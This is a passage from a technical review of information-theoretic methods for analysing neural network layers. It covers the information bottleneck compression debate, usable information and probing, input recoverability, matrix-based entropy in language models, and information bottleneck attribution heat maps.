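
The claim about SGD had less support. Saxe and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which has no variation between batches because it computes each gradient from all the training examples. Compression was about as strong as with SGD. They also found the change from steady to noisy gradients in networks that did not compress. The noise is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for compression. The presence of noisy gradients in networks that did not compress also weakens the argument about MNIST, which inferred compression from the gradients alone.

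To test the link with generalisation, they used linear networks, whose units output their weighted sums unchanged. A "teacher" network generated the labels, and a "student" network learned from them. This setting is simple enough that they could calculate the mutual information exactly, given an assumption about noise. Geiger reports that a student that generalised well and one that overfitted both showed no compression, while a tanh network that overfitted strongly did compress.

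Saxe and colleagues still found some support for the intuition behind the bottleneck. They built a task in which only part of the input mattered for the label. During training, the hidden layer's information about the irrelevant part fell, although its total information about the input rose. The fall happened while the network was fitting the labels, with no separate phase afterwards. So networks can learn to ignore irrelevant detail, but an analyst has to decide which detail to measure, because the horizontal axis of the information plane only shows information about the input as a whole.

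The dispute continued in Schwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which cites studies that found compression in ReLU networks, including a convolutional network trained on MNIST. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) agrees with the critics about tanh networks and attributes the compression in them to randomness added by the measurement.

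### Networks that round their own activations

Lorenzen and colleagues tried to end the argument by removing the need for an estimator. They trained networks in which each unit rounds its output to one of 256 levels before passing it on, so that mutual information is finite and an analyst can compute it by counting. They used the original synthetic task, trained for 8,000 epochs, and averaged 50 runs:

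| Layer | Tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Fitting and compression | Fitting and compression |
| Last hidden layer | Fitting and compression | Fitting, then a slight rise in information about the input |
| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant | Fitting, with little or no compression |

Compression in the last hidden layer of a tanh network can be a real loss of information, but the critics were right that ReLU networks can learn the task without compression.

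Nothnagel and Geiger criticised this 8-bit study for having far too few samples. Their objection seems much weaker for the synthetic task than for MNIST, because Lorenzen and colleagues used all 4,096 possible inputs to the synthetic task and so did not have to estimate any frequencies. The MNIST images are only a sample of possible handwritten digits.

Lorenzen and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST. A ReLU network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units showed small compression phases after about 1,500 epochs, but its accuracy reached only about 90%. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95%, but their charts were almost empty because every layer except the last stayed at the maximum value throughout training. Rounding more coarsely, to 16 levels, made more layers distinguishable on the synthetic task, but the networks also fitted the data less well. They concluded that the information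 bottleneck, computed exactly, is a limited tool for analysing deep learning. That seems right, since the chart showed the most detail for the networks that performed worst.

### Twenty studies compared

Geiger's review has a table with 20 entries, one of which covers two papers by the same group. It records whether each study observed compression, and whether its authors argued for or against a causal link between compression and generalisation. Cross-tabulating the two gives:

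| Compression | Studies | For a link | Against | Both | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixed results | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Not observed | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 11 |

The studies used different networks and estimators and so often measured different things, which means that counting them does not settle the question. Of the six studies that clearly saw compression, only the original presented it as an explanation of generalisation. Schwartz-Ziv himself co-wrote one of the six studies on the other side. He and Alemi examined infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which the mutual information is finite, and found no compression.

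The estimated information about the input often stays near its maximum in convolutional layers and wide hidden layers, yet networks with such layers can achieve state-of-the-art results. Researchers have also built networks that are invertible by design and perform well. So compression can't be necessary for good generalisation, and the overfitted tanh network suggests that it isn't sufficient either.

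The output layer may be an exception. Chelombiev's group and another led by Cheng found that compression there correlated with better generalisation. Geiger finds this plausible, because a network that becomes more confident produces fewer distinct patterns of output scores. But in that case, compression in the output layer mostly indicates that the network has become confident, and doesn't explain how it became so.

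### An experiment with 375 networks

Most of this evidence comes from estimates that may not measure information at all. Nothnagel and Geiger avoided that problem with their binary networks, and ran the largest reliable test so far of whether compression helps. They trained 375 networks for 3,000 epochs each, with three networks for each of 125 set-ups.

They used four datasets: the original synthetic task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They varied the number and width of layers and the strength of weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. The strength was either zero or one of ten values between 0.1 and 2. They measured information on validation data, mostly in layers with ten or fewer units, where the sample was large enough.

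For each layer they computed a compression factor:

(highest value during training − average over the last 50 epochs) / highest value

A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6 has a compression factor of 25%. Compression was common, with a factor of at least 25% in a large majority of the experiments. Weight decay could strengthen it, most clearly on the synthetic task and CIFAR-10.

The factor is a crude measure, as they admit. It is positive whenever a layer's information ends below its peak, even if it is rising again by then. In the networks they chart, the peak also came in the first epoch, because a binary network with random weights starts with a large variety of random patterns. Ordinary networks start with small activations that fall into a few bins, so a binned estimate rises at first. The early rise in the usual chart may therefore also be partly due to the binning.

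They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each layer's information about the input at the end of training with the network's accuracy. The correlation is +1 if ranking the networks by information gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and −1 if the orders are opposite. If compressed layers generalise better, the correlation should be negative.

Across 19 comparisons, it ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. Twelve were positive, all with p-values below 0.05, although two of these come from layers that were too wide for a reliable estimate. Seven were negative, four of them with p-values below 0.05. For the last hidden layer, five architectures appear with both MNIST and FashionMNIST:

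| Architecture | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Five hidden layers: 1024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units | −0.76 | −0.36 |
| LeNet5 (convolutional) | −0.57 | −0.29 |
| Three hidden layers: 50, 10 and 10 units | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Hourglass | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The sign is the same on both datasets for every architecture, so the design of the network seems to matter a great deal. The last two rows are partly explained by a hidden layer whose width varied from 2 to 10 units. Two binary units have only four possible patterns, so a layer of that width passes on at most 2 bits, and the network can give at most four different answers. With ten equally common classes, it is right at most 40% of the time. Low information and low accuracy go together in these networks because the layer is too narrow for the task, so we can learn little from this about whether compression helps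 when the layer is wide enough.

Weight decay complicates the other rows. In a small LeNet5 trained on CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay steadily reduced the information about the input, while accuracy first rose and then fell. Whether compressed layers look better or worse therefore depends on the range of settings tested. Over the whole range, the correlation was −0.26 (p = 0.14). In the first network in the table, stronger weight decay increased the information on MNIST while accuracy fell. Nothnagel and Geiger call such increases surprising and leave them to future work.

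They conclude that compressed representations do not generally perform better. The networks were small, so the result may not carry over to large ones. But the original claim also came from small networks, and this experiment tests it with far better measurements.

### Losing the wrong bits

Part of the inconsistency has a straightforward explanation, which is that a layer can become compressed by losing information that the network needs. When the label reaches the layer only through the input, a layer's information about the input splits exactly into two parts:

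I(X;L) = I(Y;L) + I(X;L|Y)

The last term is the information that the layer gives about the input once the label is known, which is irrelevant to the task. If the total falls, at least one of the two parts must have fallen, but we can't tell which from the total alone.

In the example of the eight drawings, the second layer fell to 1 bit by dropping colour, which did no harm. If it had dropped shape instead, it would also have fallen to 1 bit, but the network's answers would have been no better than chance.

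Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already seen this when they trained on only 5% of the inputs. The fitting phase looked much the same as before, but the compression phase then significantly reduced the layers' information about the label. They described this as overfitting and attributed it largely to compression, although the same paper also credited compression with preventing overfitting.

Very strong weight decay can have a similar effect for a different reason. It can prevent a network from fitting even its training data, and the network's layers may then contain little information about anything. Nothnagel and Geiger think this explanation holds in many settings but does not account for every pattern they found.

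### What an expert can learn from the chart

A chart of layer information can still help someone design or train a network. Nothnagel and Geiger give the example of a network trained on FashionMNIST, with hidden layers of 50, 10 and 10 units. Towards the end of training, the third layer's information about the input rose close to the second layer's. The third layer computes its pattern from the second layer's, so the two values can be equal only if every second-layer pattern in use leads to a different third-layer pattern. The third layer would then only relabel the second layer's patterns. Nothnagel and Geiger infer that the third layer has become obsolete, but say that confirming the relabelling would require looking at the activations.

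The inference is useful as a hint, but relabelling can be worth doing. Suppose a layer has two binary units, a and b, and the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is on. No single weighted sum and threshold can separate the two classes. Let the next layer have three units, which compute "a and b", "a or b", and a:

| a, b | Next layer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
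| 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | No |

If the four cases are equally likely, both layers contain 2 bits of information about them. But now the output layer can subtract the first unit from the second and answer "yes" if the result is 1. Removing the relabelling layer would break the network. To find out whether the layer in the FashionMNIST network is redundant, someone would have to remove it, retrain the network, and compare the accuracy.

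Overfitting can also appear in the chart. With validation data, a layer's estimated information about the label rises and then falls, and Geiger lists several studies that observed this. Information about the input changes less consistently. As the layers overfitted, they lost information about the input in the original experiment with 5% of the data but gained it in the infinitely wide networks. The useful signal is therefore the information about the label, but a developer can usually detect overfitting from validation accuracy, which is much easier to compute. The chart may add some detail about which layers are affected, and Geiger argues that it can reveal effects of regularisation that accuracy does not.

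He also thinks the information plane can open the black box "in certain aspects". These are aspects of training, such as how a layer's geometry changes or how weight decay affects it. The plane doesn't show why a particular input received its label, because two of the 50 networks in the original experiment could follow nearly the same path through it and still label that input differently.

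## Comparing the layers of a trained network

After training, when the weights are fixed, an analyst can compare the layers, for example by how much information each has about the label. By the data processing inequality, the true amount cannot increase with depth. Even so, later layers are often easier to classify from. Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier on each layer of deep image networks and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth (described in Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026).

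A small example shows how both can be true. Let a and b be two independent fair bits, and let the label be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Together the two bits determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit.

Now suppose a linear reader predicts the label. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the label is 1. When a is 1, raising the weight on a raises this probability both when b is 0, where the label is 1, and when b is 1, where the label is 0. This improves the prediction in the first case but worsens it by more in the second, and the same is true of the weight on b. The best linear reader therefore has both weights set to zero and predicts 50% every time, which leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty.

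If a layer has a unit that outputs the exclusive-or, the same reader can put a large weight on that unit and predict the label with near certainty:

| What the reader sees | True bits about the label | Bits a linear reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs a and b | 1 | 0 |
| A layer that has computed the exclusive-or | 1 | 1 |

The layer adds no information. It does a computation that the reader can't do for itself.

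### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. The analyst first chooses a family V of readers, such as all linear ones. Each reader f takes a layer's activations and gives a probability to every label. The uncertainty that remains for the best reader in the family is

H_V(Y|L) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y|L)]

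H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers that do not see the layer and have to give the same probabilities every time. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(L→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|L)

The linear reader above gets 1 − 1 = 0 bits of usable information from the inputs and 1 − 0 = 1 bit from the later layer. If V contains every possible reader, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. The definition also requires that a reader be able to ignore the layer, so usable information is never negative.

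Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information about its subject as the plain text, although hardly any reader could extract it without decrypting the message first. Usable information also depends on direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that how much a reader can learn about Y from a layer generally differs from how much it can learn about the layer from Y.

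The amount of usable information depends on the exact family of readers chosen, even when the readers are simple. Suppose a reader splits the four possible inputs with a straight line and assigns one probability to each side. The line can put (0, 0) on one side and the other three cases on the other. The uncertainty is zero on the first side and 0.92 bits on the second, where two of the three cases have the label 1. The average over the four inputs is 0.69 bits, so this reader gets 0.31 bits from the same inputs that gave the other linear reader zero bits. Anyone reporting usable information therefore has to state which family they used.

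In return, the quantity is much easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that for linear readers with limited weights, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. Their error bound depends on the length (norm) of the activation vectors and, unlike the bound for noisy networks, does not grow exponentially with the layer's width.

### How powerful should a probe be?

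Researchers trained probes on layers before anyone defined usable information, and they disagreed about what a probe's success meant. If a large probe predicts a word's part of speech from a layer, the layer may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task itself. Many researchers therefore preferred simple probes. Hewitt and Liang proposed checking a probe's selectivity, which is how much more accurate it is on the real task than on a control task that it can learn only by memorising words.

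*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argued for the opposite policy, that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex it is. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation has about a property, the right quantity to estimate is the mutual information between them. A probe's average log score gives a lower bound on it, as with the neural estimators described earlier, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, it is a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe learned the task.

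To put their estimates in context, they compared each representation with a simpler one derived from it. They studied BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, taking the rest of the sentence into account. The simpler version kept only the identity of the word. The difference in information,

I(T;R) − I(T;c(R))

where T is the grammatical property, R is BERT's vector and c(R) is the simpler version, is what the context contributes. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher than for the simpler version in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, it was higher in all of them, but by at most 12%. Theory says that the true difference can't be negative, but each term has its own estimation error, so the estimated difference can be.

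Pimentel and colleagues also argued that BERT's vectors contain the same information about grammar as the sentence itself because, as in the deterministic networks discussed earlier, different inputs almost never produce the same vectors. A perfect probe would therefore give every layer the same score, so the scores could not distinguish the layers. They concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

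Their argument about how to estimate mutual information seems right, but it is also a good reason not to use mutual information to compare layers. Usable information is more suitable, provided that the family of readers fits the question. A classifier's last hidden layer usually passes through a single linear step before the output, so a linear probe has about the same power as the rest of the network. For an earlier layer, the rest of the network is a much stronger reader, so a linear probe will understate what the network could extract. Testing whether the network does extract it requires interventions.

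*Bird's Eye* (2021) mentions another way to deal with the probe's size, Voita and Titov's use of minimum description length, which counts the length of the probe's description as well as its errors. The best estimate does not necessarily give the most insight. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) looks for the units that encode a property and ranks probes by how much information they find, but acknowledges that this score differs from what researchers want to know, such as whether few or many units encode the property.

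### How much of its input a layer passes on

Spiridonov and colleagues applied the idea of a limited reader to the input instead of the label. They asked how much of a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output, and tested nine image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The networks are convolutional, which means that each layer applies the same filters to many small patches of its input. A patch of K by K positions with C channels contains K²C numbers, and the layer turns it into one number per filter. For each layer, Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch from each of 40,000 images, recorded the layer's output for it, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch. They then tested the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images. Their measure, which they call recoverability, is

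R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction / variance of the patches)

R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average patch. Xu and colleagues had shown that R² from linear regression, multiplied by the variance, is a special case of usable information.

In seven of the nine networks, recoverability among layers with filters larger than one position fell from almost perfect at the start to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end. But depth predicted recoverability poorly in networks that alternate between different types of layer. The rank correlation between depth and recoverability was −0.97 in VGG16, which repeats one type of layer, but −0.28 in ResNet50 and −0.18 in MobileNetV2, neither of which was significant.

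A layer's effective compression was a more consistent predictor. This is the number of directions needed to account for 98% of the variance in the layer's input patches, divided by the number of filters. The correlation ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 in the eight networks with enough layers to analyse. Four layers of ResNet50 with identical shapes show the difference it makes:

| Layer, in order of depth | Numbers in a patch per filter | Effective compression | Recoverability |
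|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 9 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 9 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 9 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

This relationship follows partly from arithmetic. A linear decoder that receives 128 numbers can reconstruct at most 128 directions of variation, so if the patches vary in more directions than that, it has to lose some of them.

To find out what training contributes, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones and kept its input the same. In 10 of 13 networks (the original nine and four trained on smaller images), slightly less of the input was recoverable with the trained weights than with random ones. The average difference ranged from −0.103 to +0.039, so a layer's recoverability seems to come mostly from its shape and its input.

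They also copied single properties of the trained weights into the random ones. Copying the directions the trained weights respond to (their singular vectors) raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks. Copying either how strongly the weights amplify different directions or how often each unit is active lowered it in all 13. In ResNet50 these effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a net difference of −0.003. No single property accounted for the difference in every network.

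Recoverability has limits as a measure of information. It concerns only the layer's own input, so a late layer can score close to 1 by preserving that input, even if earlier layers have removed most of the photograph. It also gives more weight to the parts of the input that vary most. Suppose a patch consists of two independent numbers, one equally likely to be 10 or −10 and the other equally likely to be 1 or −1. A layer that passes on only the larger number retains 1 bit and has a recoverability of 0.99. A layer that passes on only the smaller number also retains 1 bit but has a recoverability of 0.01. If the label depended on the smaller number, the second layer would be the useful one despite its lower score.

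Spiridonov and colleagues tested this problem in small cases where they could compute the information exactly. When they compared encoders trained for a task with random ones, the linear decoder correctly identified which retained more information in only 67.8% of pairs. More powerful decoders also recovered more information from layers that compress their input, and the study failed two quality checks set in advance for those decoders. The sign of the difference between trained and random weights was more robust, staying the same in 18 of 20 cases when the researchers replaced the linear decoder with their largest one.

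### Entropy in language models

Most recent comparisons of layers in language models use another quantity, matrix-based entropy. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer produces a vector for each token. Put these vectors into a matrix Z, one per row, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. Each eigenvalue measures how much the vectors extend in one direction. Dividing by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and the entropy is

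S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is the most common formula in a family of similar ones. If all the vectors lie along one line, S is 0. If two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, S is 1 bit. A low value means a few directions dominate, which researchers in this field call compression.

Matrix-based entropy measures the geometry of a layer's vectors. If one of the two perpendicular vectors becomes ten times longer, S falls from 1 bit to 0.08, even though the stretching can be undone and so loses no information. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) connects matrix-based entropy to mutual information through the inequality I(X;L) ≤ H(L), treating it as analogous to H(L). But the inequality does not hold when matrix-based entropy replaces H(L). If a thousand prompts produced vectors of different lengths along the same line, every prompt could be identified from its vector, yet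 the layer's matrix-based entropy would be 0.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean and colleagues) tested vectors from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classifying, clustering and ranking texts. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are autoregressive (they predict each token from the ones before it), BERT, which processes the whole text at once, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. That alone is weak evidence, because one of a model's many intermediate layers could do better by chance. But the advantage also appeared in the average over all 32 tasks, where it ranged from 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle. A plausible reason, which the paper mentions, is that the last layer becomes too specialised in the model's original training task.

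Entropy within a prompt fell sharply in Pythia's middle layers. The drop grew during training and was larger in bigger models. BERT's entropy stayed high across its layers, and Mamba's varied less than Pythia's.

Skean and colleagues also compared seven measures of the layers, including entropy, with average performance on the tasks. They report strong correlations for all seven in the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia. The strongest were for measures of how stable the vectors are when typing errors are added to the text, and of how sharply the vectors turn from one token to the next. Each correlation is across the 24 layers of one model, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, so there are fewer than 24 independent observations.

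It is also unclear whether compression makes the middle layers good. BERT's intermediate layers outperformed its last layer too, without a comparable dip in entropy. In four of the five image models that Skean and colleagues tested, accuracy kept rising up to the final layers. The exception was AIM, the only autoregressive one, which had both a dip in entropy and its best accuracy in the middle. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training causes the dip. These results fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because the five models differ in other ways.

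Their interpretation of entropy also changes with the model. In Pythia, where lower entropy accompanied better performance, they describe lower entropy as filtering out noise. A version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training in mathematical reasoning had higher entropy than the original, which they describe as preserving richer context. Both descriptions may be right, but if so, a layer's entropy alone doesn't indicate whether the layer is good.

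### What researchers do with the profiles

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used entropy to choose layers for speculative decoding, which speeds up language models. In this method, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once. Some draft models receive vectors from a few of the large model's layers, and engineers usually choose these layers by position. Goel and colleagues instead searched for sets of layers whose combined vectors have high entropy, then trained a draft model on each set and counted how many of its tokens the large model accepted.

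On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the paper's three layers beat the standard three by 1.6–2.2%, and a single well-chosen layer did about as well as the standard three. On a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, the paper's three layers had much higher entropy than the standard ones (0.910 against 0.687) but did 1.0% worse on average. The paper attributes this to Llama's layers being more alike. Higher entropy was a useful guide in Qwen3, but layers with lower entropy did better in Pythia, so whether higher or lower entropy is preferable depends on the model and the use.

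Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, estimated entropy differently. They trained a small network to convert a layer's vectors into low-entropy patterns of zeros and ones, and to approximately reconstruct the vectors from those patterns. Their estimates were accurate on artificial data with known entropy. They then applied the method to a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, using 262,144 texts.

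Cho and colleagues found that entropy at a given position in the text rose with depth. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, because a token's vector in a later layer also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens. Cho and colleagues measured variety across many texts at one position, while Skean and colleagues measured it across the tokens of one text, so the rise doesn't contradict the dip in Pythia.

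Cho and colleagues put solved examples before a film review whose sentiment the model had to judge. Entropy at the last token fell as the number of examples rose. They suggest that models learn from examples in a prompt by removing irrelevant information. The model may instead become more certain that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", which would make its vectors vary less. The entropy profile can't distinguish between these explanations.

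In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) estimated mutual information between the layers of gpt-oss-20b, a large language model, by counting which subnetworks, or experts, each layer selected. Each of the 24 layers sends every token to 4 of 32 experts. A layer has 35,960 possible selections, so its selection has at most 15.1 bits of entropy. The entropy estimates for all 24 layers added up to 206 bits, out of a possible 363. Selections in layers 1 to 7 had high mutual information with each other, while those around layer 11 had less with both earlier and later layers.

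The counts for single layers are probably reliable, but the main dataset had 100 million tokens, far fewer than the roughly 1.3 billion possible pairs of selections for two layers. Nuriyev and Kulp use the mutual information between layers mainly for qualitative comparison, which seems appropriate. They were studying privacy, and their decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens in short texts from the selections in all 24 layers. They did not test whether the layers with the highest entropy were enough to recover the text. The mutual information values also do not indicate what the shared information is about.

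### A claim about influence

The work described so far mostly makes modest claims about decisions. Dabounou and Baazzouz (2024) make stronger ones in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability Through Conductance-Based Information Plane Analysis*. They say their method identifies the hidden layers that contribute most to a network's performance and makes each layer's role in decisions easier to understand.

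Their method keeps the information plane but replaces each layer's activations with what they call conductance:

C = (∂L/∂X) · X

The first factor is how much the layer's activations change when the input changes slightly, and the second is the input itself. They then plot how much information C has about the input and about the label. They interpret a large amount of information about the label as a sign that the layer is essential for accurate predictions.

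The formula contains no term for the network's output. If a layer has a unit that responds strongly to colour and every later layer ignores it, the unit still has high conductance. In the two networks they tested, VGG16 and ResNet50, conductance is also less different from the activations than it seems. Both networks are built from steps that are linear over small regions, so near any given input

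L = (∂L/∂X) · X + B

where B is the combined effect of the constants that the network adds along the way. Conductance is therefore just the activations minus B. It describes how the layer responds to the input, and leaves open what the rest of the network does with that response.

Dabounou and Baazzouz tested the method by charting the two networks on ImageNet. In ResNet50, information about the label peaked at layer 6, and they divided the layers into groups with different roles, such as filtering and reconstruction. As support, they note that the chart agrees with another measure they propose, which combines entropy with information about neighbouring layers and the label. Two measures of the same layers can agree without either measuring influence. They did not remove or alter any layer to see whether those with high values mattered more, and they ran no tests with people.

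Their charts of ordinary activations also show information about the label rising with depth. They report the same rise with binning, kernel, nearest-neighbour and neural estimators, and conclude that it is a real property of deep networks. The data processing inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, including a finite set of photographs, which rules out one of their explanations, that the inequality may fail for particular sets of inputs such as natural images. A better explanation is that each estimator has a limited ability to extract information, and therefore finds more information about the label in layers where it is easier to extract. If so, the charts show something like usable information, under limits that come with the estimator and that nobody chose deliberately.

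### Choosing a layer and explaining a decision

Skean et al. and Goel et al. tested their choices of layer sensibly. Someone who wants to classify texts or train a draft model needs to know which layer's vectors will work best, and can find out by trying them. A measure that predicts the best layer with less computation is useful whether or not it estimates mutual information correctly.

But in these tests a new model, such as a classifier or a draft model, uses the layer. An explanation of the network's own decision must describe how its later layers use the same vectors, which may be quite different. Suppose a network must report the bit a, and a unit in one of its layers also computes the exclusive-or of a and b, which the later layers ignore. A linear probe gets 1 bit about the exclusive-or from that layer, so the layer is a good choice for a new model that needs the exclusive-or. Yet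 the network would give the same answers if that unit were always zero.

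## Explaining one decision through a layer

Mutual information is an average over a dataset. To explain one decision, an analyst needs a quantity that has a value for that single input, and preferably for each part of it.

### From an average to one input

Mutual information is the average of a divergence that each input x has separately:

I(X;L) = E[ D(P(L|x) ‖ P(L)) ]

P(L) is the distribution of the layer's activations over the whole dataset, and P(L|x) is their distribution for the input x alone. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

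In a deterministic layer, an input x always produces the same pattern, so the divergence is log₂(1/p), where p is the share of inputs that produce that pattern. Suppose a layer produces one pattern for the two red circles among the eight drawings and another for the remaining six. The divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits for a red circle and log₂(8/6) = 0.42 bits for any other drawing. The average over all eight drawings is 0.81 bits, which is I(X;L).

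These scores measure how unusual the layer's response is. A blue circle and a red square both score 0.42 bits, and the score doesn't show which part of the drawing mattered. In an ordinary network, nearly all of a dataset's N inputs score log₂ N, because each produces a different activation vector. To get a useful number for a single image, researchers have mostly added noise and then divided the information among the parts of the image.

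### Replacing activations with noise

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which several later methods build on. An attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. IBA adds noise to one layer of a trained image network, without changing the network's weights, in a way meant to preserve the prediction.

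Let ℓ be a unit's activation for the image, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of that unit's activations over many images. IBA replaces ℓ with

z = λℓ + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the unit. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged. At λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise.

The values of λ for all units form a mask, which IBA fits to one image by minimising

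cross-entropy + β × information

The cross-entropy is high when the network gives the target class a low probability. β sets how strongly information is penalized, so a larger β lets less through, whereas in the original bottleneck formula a larger β preserved more detail. Schulz and colleagues start with λ at about 0.993 everywhere, run ten copies of the image with different noise, and adjust the mask in ten steps. They also blur the mask while fitting it, because some layers skip positions and the mask would otherwise develop a grid pattern.

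The information term is the KL divergence between z's distribution for this image and its distribution over all images. Nobody can compute the second distribution exactly, so Schulz and colleagues use a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ in its place, and treat the units as independent. If s = (ℓ − μ)/σ is the activation's distance from its average, one unit's estimate in bits is

−log₂(1 − λ) + [λ²s² + (1 − λ)² − 1] / (2 ln 2)

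For example:

| λ | Average activation (s = 0) | Unusual activation (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |

IBA adds up the estimates at each position of the layer, stretches the resulting grid to the size of the image, and displays it over the photograph as a heat map with a scale in bits. In one example, monkeys' faces had up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree had almost none.

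The estimate, averaged over inputs, is an upper bound on the mutual information between the layer and its noisy version. This is because it exceeds the true value by the divergence between z's real distribution and the Gaussian, and a divergence can't be negative.

The bound can fail for individual images, though. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for 49.5% of images, −1 for another 49.5%, and 0 for the remaining 1%. At λ = 0.9, these three values remain distinguishable despite the noise. An activation of 0 therefore narrows the possibilities to 1% of images, which provides log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of information. The formula gives only 2.61 bits because 0 is the unit's average, and values near the average are the most common under a Gaussian. The numbers on a heat map for one image can therefore be too low as well as too high.

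### What a blank region means

Schulz and colleagues say that a region with zero bits is guaranteed to be unnecessary for the prediction. This follows from the method for positions in the layer. A score of exactly zero means that later layers received only noise from that position, so if the network still predicts the class, it did not need the original activations there.

Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that, when no noise is added, the network may still use information that the mask marks as unnecessary. If a photograph shows two monkeys, for example, the mask may keep one and blank out the other, although the network normally responds to both.

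The step from the layer to the image is also approximate. Each position in a middle layer responds to a patch of pixels, and neighbouring patches overlap, so noise at one position doesn't stop information about the pixels underneath from reaching the next layer through a neighbouring position. The guarantee therefore applies to parts of the layer and doesn't extend to the parts of the photograph that a person looks at.

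It is also unclear which decision the map explains. ResNet-50, one of the two networks that Schulz and colleagues tested, classified 76.0% of images correctly without a mask. With a mask fitted to each image at their preferred β, it classified 98.4% correctly. The mask therefore corrected the network's answer for at least 22% of the images, by suppressing evidence against the correct class. For those images, the heat map shows what would have been enough for the right answer, but the person presumably wants to know why the network gave the wrong one. An analyst could choose the network's actual answer as the target instead, but the mask would still remove evidence against that answer, which also affected the network's decision.

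Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the mask without being given the label. With the predicted masks and the same β, accuracy fell to 66.0%, so the increase to 98.4% came from fitting each mask to a known label.

### How the maps scored

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on ImageNet photographs. In their degradation test, they divided each image into square tiles and replaced the tiles one by one with a constant value, once from the highest-scored tile to the lowest and once in the reverse order. If a map is good, the network's score for the class should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they rated each method by the area between the two curves. They also counted how many of the highest-scored pixels lay inside a hand-drawn box around the object.

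| Test | IBA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | 0.572 | 0.565 |
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | 0.571 | 0.577 |
| Degradation, VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.555 |
| Degradation, VGG-16, 14×14 tiles | 0.585 | 0.576 |
| Box, ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.468 |
| Box, VGG-16 | 0.593 | 0.441 |

IBA's large lead is in the box test, which is less relevant to faithfulness. A network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a faithful map would then highlight the tracks and score badly. In the degradation test, which involves the network's output, IBA's lead over GuidedGrad-CAM, a gradient-based method, was small, and IBA was slightly behind in one of the four settings. IBA also did well in a test that masks random sets of pixels and correlates their total attribution with the fall in the class score. Its maps changed when Schulz and colleagues randomised the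 network's weights.

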